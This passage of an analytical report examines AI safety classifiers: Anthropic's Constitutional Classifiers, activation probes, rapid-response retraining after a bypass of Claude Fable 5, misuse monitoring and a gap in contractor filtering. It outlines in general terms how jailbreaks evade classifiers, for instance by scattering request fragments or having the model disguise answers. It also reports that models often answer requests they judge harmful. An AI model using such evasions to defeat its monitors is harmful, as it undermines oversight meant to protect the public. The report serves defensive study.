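Antivirus companies train their detectors largely on malware that criminals wrote. Developers of safety classifiers have far fewer real examples, because few people ask an AI model for help with something like a chemical weapon, and their conversations are private. Some developers therefore have a language model write most of the training examples. The AI company Anthropic has described this process in detail for Constitutional Classifiers, the system it introduced in January 2025 to guard its Claude models and rebuilt a year later.

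### From written rules to training examples

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a list in plain English of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap is made, and everyday topics, such as making a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a fake ID, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons and leaves those requests to Claude's own safety training.

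Developers then turn the two lists into training data in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, writes requests in every category on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools translate and reword the examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes.
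4. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several messages.
5. The developers add ordinary harmless requests and answers from outside contractors.

Examples generated from the allowed list make the classifier more robust, even though they contain no attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained one version without these examples, with the contractors' material as its only harmless data. Adding the examples back improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. They help because a classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry will give harmless questions high scores. Its developers then have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, so more attacks go undetected.

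### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The first system used two classifiers, both fine-tuned from existing language models. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads only the answer. The input classifier also blocks attempts to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

Users see an answer appear word by word, and checking it only at the end would make them wait much longer to start reading. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training data consists of the beginnings of answers, each with the label of the complete answer. From these it learns to estimate from the text so far whether the whole answer will be harmful.

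Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and the scores at the end of four successive sentences are 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The user sees the first three sentences and perhaps part of the fourth before the system stops the answer. One score above the threshold stops the answer, even if later scores would have been lower. To account for this, training gradually shifts from comparing each token's score with the correct label separately to using the highest score so far.

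A classifier of this kind can correctly block an answer, but only after the user has seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, and the system blocked 96.70% of them. In 117 cases, the part a user would have seen before the cut-off was already harmful, according to a language model they used as a judge.

### Two systems and two sets of results

The best-known results come from two versions. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it by red teaming, in which people have permission to attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 participated actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and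 each answer needed at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give.

None of the 113 reports they submitted achieved this. Under a stricter standard that required full detail, no report answered more than five questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why they usually describe it as over 3,000 hours.

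However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifier, although a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

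The second version covered only chemical weapons and was practical to run. It had a much longer allowed list. It left out the generated attacks from step 4 because the "harmless" examples from that step were too similar to forbidden ones and confused the training. Sharma and colleagues tested it on generated jailbreak attempts, including 5,681 held-out attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Claude with the classifiers refused over 95% of the held-out attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The 95% figure may be slightly optimistic, because they chose the thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in a larger collection that included the held-out ones.

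The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

As with malware detectors, the false alarm rate varies widely between kinds of input. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from one standard set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those from a much harder set. They blocked 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. People with a professional interest in the subject are therefore the most likely to trigger a false alarm. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

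### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of its classifiers that covered chemical weapons. It reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. In the last two, four participants got all eight answers, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

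The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them after a bypass. Still, participants found a universal jailbreak in roughly as many hours as people had spent on the prototype without finding one. The 95% refusal rate on generated attempts had given little indication of this, because an attacker needs only one successful method and the generated attempts didn't include it.

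### Reading the request and the answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two general weaknesses of the original design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, so the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, so the output classifier, which could not see the request, did not flag it. Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate, but by widely varying amounts.

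The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and keeps reading as the model answers. It took 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, a smaller classifier first checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so a high rate of false alarms is acceptable. The final version replaced it with a probe that reads the model's internal activations and uses even less computation.

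The table compares the four systems. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation (first system = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Red-teaming queries | Flaws per thousand queries | Refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
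| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Four of the 13 flaws in the older design let attackers get answers to all eight questions with half the detail, and these four took an average of 27 hours to find.

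The flaw counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system had the same flaw rate as the two-stage one, red teamers would be expected to find about 1.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, and they found one. There is stronger evidence that all three newer systems improve on the old one. Together they had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the old system's rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic changed the payments and half of the questions during the testing.

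Participants in the paid programme found no jailbreak of the two-stage system that answered every question in full detail. According to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of flaws per thousand queries therefore measures how hard a system is for a particular group to break, and a low number doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak exists. Cunningham and colleagues report no similar expert attack on the final system.

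### Probes on the model's activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text at each stage. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. For a linear probe, the score after token *t* is

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. This is the same calculation that the toy malware detector used, with activations in place of hand-chosen features. It costs very little because the model has to compute the activations anyway. A probe on a large model needs several hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

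Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the weighted sums over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. The second change addressed a problem with giving every token the label of its whole conversation. When two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one becomes harmful later, the probe learns to score the shared beginning at about 0.5. They therefore gave most weight during training to the tokens with the highest scores. This lets the probe score the beginning as harmless with almost no penalty, but gives it a large penalty for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

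In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of their scores determines the verdict. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, this combination worked better than either part alone, and better than two ordinary classifiers together. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe could catch some attacks that the larger classifier missed.

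Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal state. Research at Google DeepMind suggests caution about this claim. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using prompts written by experts, ordinary user traffic and generated conversations. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

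Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts, and many of the probes failed on long ones. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and 20 harmful ones score +5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt labels it harmless. The probe they selected uses the strongest response instead, as MalConv does. It takes the highest average over any ten-token window, which in this example would be +5 if ten of the harmful tokens were adjacent.

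The table gives error rates in percent. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and the "maximum only" probe uses the highest-scoring tokens without averaging. For the last column, a language model rewrote each attack as part of a story.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
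| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Maximum only (20 parts) | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.5 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

The selected probe handled long inputs without training on any long examples, which would have made training 22 times as expensive. One automated rewrite of attacks still got past it more than 40% of the time, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. However, harmful cybersecurity requests are especially hard to detect because they closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems.

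### False alarms in ten million exchanges

Small percentages matter when a service has many users. In ten million harmless exchanges, an extra refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.05% means 5,000. The 5,000 is an upper limit, because Cunningham and colleagues counted every refused query, including any that deserved refusal.

Even at the lower rate, most flags could be false alarms. Suppose 100 of the ten million exchanges are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 95. About one flag in 400 is correct if there are 38,000 false alarms, and about one in 53 if there are 5,000 flags in total.

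Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but this probably exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38% figure comes from a small sample and reflects only 19 extra refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design in ordinary use, it refused 0.073% of queries. The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that, and slightly higher than the rates of the two intermediate systems.

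### Coverage, speed and labels

Generated data can be much more varied than data collected only from attacks a company has already seen. A developer can ask for examples in every category on a list, in many languages, including attacks that no user has tried yet. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved as they added training data and more ways of rewording it.

New data is also quick to produce. If a classifier keeps blocking harmless questions about a topic, developers can add the topic to the allowed list, generate examples and retrain. Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms this way in early experiments. They also say the method let them respond to weaknesses during development without collecting data by hand.

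Labels are easier to obtain too. Malware labels depend on antivirus products, which can all miss the same new threat, whereas a generated example comes with a label because the developer requested either harmful or harmless content. That label can still be wrong, since the model may refuse to write the harmful answer or go off topic, and an example near the boundary between harmful and harmless may belong on the other side. Because of these errors, Sharma and colleagues filtered their data and left the generated attacks out of the second system.

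### Shared blind spots

The main worry about generated data is that the classifier may inherit the gaps in what the generating model writes. If that model never produces a certain kind of disguise, the classifier won't be trained to recognise it. A test set from the same source won't reveal the gap.

No experiment on Constitutional Classifiers tests this directly, for example by comparing classifiers trained on the output of different models. The closest evidence is that two ordinary classifiers trained on the same kind of generated data gave more similar scores than a classifier and a probe did. But the probe had also trained on data from that source, so the similarity may come more from how the classifiers work than from their training data. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on generated tests can overfit their systems to a limited set of cases, and they recommend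 regular human red teaming.

How developers choose the attacks may also matter. Training on random edits did little to harden a malware detector, and Lucas and colleagues had to search for inputs that the detector currently misclassified. Most of the variation in Constitutional Classifiers comes from translation, rewording and known jailbreak styles, which don't involve such a search. The second system still did well against techniques missing from its training data, so broad variation seems to help more with language than random edits did with program files.

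### From generated conversations to real ones

A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons shows how a test on generated data can mislead. Anthropic developed the classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which supplied a list of warning signs. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the agency drew up the list during a year of red teaming. The agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on generated prompts that both could see.

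The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so probably only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts could still flag none in a sample of 80.

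On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the headlines. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, which provides more context. The classifier also caught test attacks by Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concludes that it works well in practice, but gives no detection or false-positive rate for real conversations. It acknowledges that ambiguous conversations are hard to represent with generated data.

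Studies of openly available guard models, a type of safety classifier, also find that accuracy falls on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop among the models listed was 6.5 percentage points, but that model was only 56.2% accurate on the public prompts.

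Part of the reported drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, which most guard models easily classify as harmless, while nearly all the new prompts were harmful. LlamaGuard-3-8B reportedly lost 26 points, but by a calculation from Young's figures, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it may not have got worse. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard did get worse, catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

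The cause of that decline is less clear. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, or the new ones may be harder, since Young wrote them to sound like ordinary business or research requests. Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information. A guard model is arguably right to allow this question. The study also does not separate models trained on generated data from others, and it does not include the classifiers that companies such as Anthropic use themselves.

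A change of dataset can also have a much smaller effect. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a small guard model had an F1 score of 87.54 out of 100 on a public test set after training on data from the same collection, and 82.07 after training on a different one. However, both collections were public datasets made for the same purpose, and nobody wrote the test prompts to get past this model.

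## Retraining AI safety classifiers after a bypass

When a jailbreak gets past a safety classifier, the developer can retrain the classifier on it, as antivirus companies do with evasive files. One example isn't much to learn from, so a language model first writes many variants of it. Researchers call this rapid response. In published tests, it stops nearly all attacks that resemble the new training data but sometimes causes more false alarms. It is harder to find out how well a retrained classifier will do against the next attack, and that question remained open after a bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

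### Many variants from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed the method because attackers kept breaking stronger defences, some within hours of release. Peng and colleagues suggested that developers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them, and block each type of jailbreak after seeing a few examples.

Peng and colleagues tested this on three language models, each guarded by Llama Guard 2, an openly available classifier that reads users' requests. The attacks used six published jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful example. A language model then summarised how the example worked and wrote up to 1,000 imitations that asked for other harmful things. They fine-tuned the classifier on these imitations and on harmless requests from real users, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

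With one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6% on average. It fell by 93.6% for modified versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen.

When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated until the dataset was as large as the one with imitations, 12% of attacks still succeeded. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. The improvement evidently came from the variety of the examples and not just from more training.

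They also tried a defence that resembles malware signatures, in which a language model writes text patterns that match the known jailbreaks. With one example of each strategy, this defence cut the success rate of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effectiveness against the modified strategies than the retrained classifier did.

These results probably overstate how well the method would do against a determined attacker. The test attacks came from fixed sets, so nobody searched for a way past the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer responds might design attacks around it. The low number of extra refusals may also be an underestimate, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection.

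Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check could recognise harmful answers after users had received them. At least one attacker therefore succeeds with each new jailbreak. That may be tolerable when causing harm takes many exchanges, but not when a single answer is enough.

### Anthropic's tests of rapid response

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from the red teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and retrained the classifier on those variants. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

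Splitting the prompts by date is more realistic than splitting them at random, because a developer can only learn from attacks that have already happened. But the people who wrote the later prompts were still attacking the old classifier, and many probably kept using methods that had worked earlier. The 0.53% figure therefore measures protection against attacks similar to the earlier ones, before anyone had tried to get past the new classifier.

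Anthropic could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one to two hours, although releasing it could take days. It planned on one to ten days for adjustments of this kind, and weeks to months for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness. Hu and Tan think delay keeps antivirus companies behind attackers, and generated variants remove most of that delay.

The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless questions. Its false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse this by generating more examples of harmless advanced biology.

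Whether a response within days is fast enough depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic assumed that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a few days would be of limited use. Its public challenge provides some support for this assumption, because participants who already had seven of the eight answers needed at least three more hours to get the last one. Anthropic accepted that its protection was weaker against someone who needs only a little help.

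It also estimated how often rapid response would be too late. By that estimate, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days, or about 73 days a year at the upper end.

### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic gave it the strictest safeguards it had ever applied. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

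On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

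Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore usually leads to an answer from a weaker model rather than a refusal. That is still a real loss for someone who chose Fable 5 because they needed the stronger model.

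The extra false alarms are unsurprising. The update had to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, which Anthropic describes as routine defensive security work, and a classifier that learns to block such work will tend to block other ordinary programming that resembles it.

### Safety margins

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5's is much larger than any earlier model's. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories and described how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each one.

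| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding malware from antivirus products | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

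An invented example shows how a margin can limit a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier blocks any request that scores 0.6 or above. A request to plan a complex attack scores 0.9, and a request to find a common type of flaw scores 0.7. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 0.4 brings them down to 0.5 and 0.3, so both get through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.4, the classifier blocks the complex attack even with the jailbreak, and only the less dangerous request gets through. But it now also blocks a harmless debugging request that scores 0.45, which used to pass.

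The margin helps only if a jailbreak lowers scores by a limited amount. In the toy malware detector, adding two features lowered a program's score from 0.95 to 0.38, which would have defeated a margin of this size. A larger margin makes an attacker's task harder, but a jailbreak could still work on the most dangerous requests.

Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users and accepted this so it could make the model's other abilities widely available. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the company's separate restrictions on biology "draconian" but agreed that they showed it was taking the danger seriously.

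### How serious the bypass was

The government considered the Amazon report serious enough to restrict both models, but Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the technique reached only into the safety margin and gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

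This is a good argument about the answers Amazon obtained, but a weaker one about the technique, which might have produced more than the researchers got from it. Anthropic says the technique gave access to just one borderline behaviour, but the company ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This support is more independent, although it comes through Anthropic.

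Part of the problem was that developers and governments had no common standard for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines scores for four properties:

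- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 however broad or easy it is.

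A jailbreak's rating can change over time, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's demonstration, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks would presumably also rate CJS-0. That rating may be right, but it would rest largely on Anthropic's own comparison, and Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute. The scale will be more useful for settling disagreements if someone other than the model's developer measures the capability gain.

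### The known jailbreak and the next one

Anthropic's figure of over 99% measures how often the new classifier blocks a technique its developers already knew. It corresponds to the 100% detection that Hu and Tan's retrained random forest reached in each round, before MalGAN adapted and detection fell back to zero.

Anthropic published no figure for how well the new classifier performs once attackers adapt to it. Researchers could test this by giving skilled red teamers the new classifier and the details of the old bypass, then measuring how long they take to find another way to elicit the same behaviour. Comparing that with the time needed against the old classifier would show whether the update made attacks harder in general or only blocked the old bypass. The government researchers' tests may have covered some of this, but Anthropic gives only their overall verdict.

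Anthropic expects more jailbreaks. It wrote that making a model fully robust is probably impossible, and it aims to find the serious jailbreaks before criminals do. At the end of June it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although expert red teamers were still looking. It started a programme through which outside researchers can report possible bypasses.

Some later evidence exists, but it doesn't fill the gap. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August risk report indicates that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. That discussion, which concerned the biological classifiers, suggests that a developer's own testing and paid programmes can miss bypasses that a skilled outside team finds.

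Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them used Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means collecting a model's answers without permission to train another model. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the classifiers. Fable 5 was widely available for only about two months of that period, and the report covers selected notable cases from the misuse that Anthropic detected. Attackers could also use other Claude models with less strict safeguards.

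### Catching what the classifier misses

A classifier that runs during a conversation must be fast, use little compute, and rarely interrupt harmless users. These limits are looser for checks that run afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan included larger classifiers that examine conversations later, payments of up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and contractors who monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. These measures can't undo a harmful answer, but they can supply the examples needed for rapid response.

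*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a check that uses less compute. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then generates an assessment of whether the request might be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review the case, with one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the results, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few more words.

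On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, not how much misuse both systems miss. Some of the apparent false positives may also be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. With self-assessment, which it began using in June, Anthropic has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and it has used the findings to improve its other classifiers.

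A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier system. It is much more reasonable for choosing which conversations to examine further, especially since each flag comes with a priority and an explanation.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on a model to judge the same conversation in which a jailbreak has just fooled it. A separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker's prompt hasn't already compromised it. He expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that nothing a model says can override.

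A model that gives a harmful answer may still be able to identify the request as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that language models often answer requests that they correctly classify as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than 50%. Asking a general model whether a request was harmful also worked much better than the specialised commercial filters in the same comparison, some of which detected almost no jailbreaks that used techniques new to them.

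A second look by the same model can therefore catch a lot. It would be less reliable against someone who writes a prompt to mislead the model both when it answers and when it assesses. The 78% figure doesn't show how much less reliable, because it averages over all the conversations the stronger classifier flagged, presumably including many that Claude refused.

Other checks look for harm that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can expose a click farm, for example, whose requests look innocent individually but suspicious in their volume and pattern. The system also flags clearly harmful uses that nobody had listed in advance.

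All of these methods need access to conversations, which some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that entered public testing in November. It helps these customers find misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in their own cloud storage.

### Contractor traffic without filters

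In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a failure that retraining could not have prevented, because the classifiers weren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) sets out the details. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

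The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the classifier's blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review, so the checks behind the classifier gave no protection.

Nobody needed a jailbreak to take advantage of this. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Many of the outside companies that hired them had no screening that would have stopped someone with dangerous intentions, and Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have gotten a job at one.

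Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from authorised red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes. This is fairly reassuring, but staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they would have missed any dangerous conversations it failed to recognise.

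Anthropic had anticipated this type of failure in its safeguards plan of May 2025. It said it would test whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. It also said it would treat a period without working output classifiers as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such periods to be rare. The gap opened that May and lasted eleven months. It affected a limited group, not the public, but for them it was far longer than the few days that rapid response is meant to take.

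In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had avoided them entirely, without finding a jailbreak. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap led to real harm. But it has raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks similar undiscovered gaps are more likely.

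## Which conditions of the malware result hold for AI safety classifiers

MalGAN was tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker could get as many verdicts as needed, add features that were assumed not to harm the program, and use a generator for the search. There was only one detector to evade, and any altered program it labelled benign counted as a success. The attacker also knew the detector's feature list, but that matters less here, because a safety classifier usually takes the text itself as input, much as a byte-level detector takes the file itself.

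| Condition | MalGAN's experiments | Safety classifier on a company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Free verdicts | Unlimited labels, with nobody watching | The company receives every request |
| Free additions | Extra features assumed harmless to the program | The model has to work through any disguise and may answer worse |
| One checkpoint | One detector reading one feature list | Often checks on both the request and the answer |
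| Low bar for success | One altered program that passes | For weapons, correct answers to most of many questions |
| Automated search | A trained generator | People, sometimes with automated tools |

### Private copies and hosted services

MalGAN needed about 1.3 million verdicts to defeat a random forest, by the rough count given earlier. Someone with a copy of an antivirus product can collect that many on a private machine without the vendor knowing. A company that hosts an AI model, however, sees each request and the account that sent it, so it can keep logs, limit the number of requests and ban accounts that keep setting off the classifier.

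This should make an attack like MalGAN's much harder, but there is little direct evidence of how much harder. Anthropic's red teamers sent about 198,000 queries to its final classifier system, but they had permission, so the red-teaming figures don't include whatever protection bans provide. A customer who sent that many requests about weapons would stand out, though a determined attacker can open many accounts. MalProtect, which watches for suspicious sequences of queries to a malware detector, was built for this problem, but it was not tested on safety classifiers.

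A hosted classifier also still gives verdicts. A user who can see that the system has blocked a request has learned one label, which is all MalGAN got from each query.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

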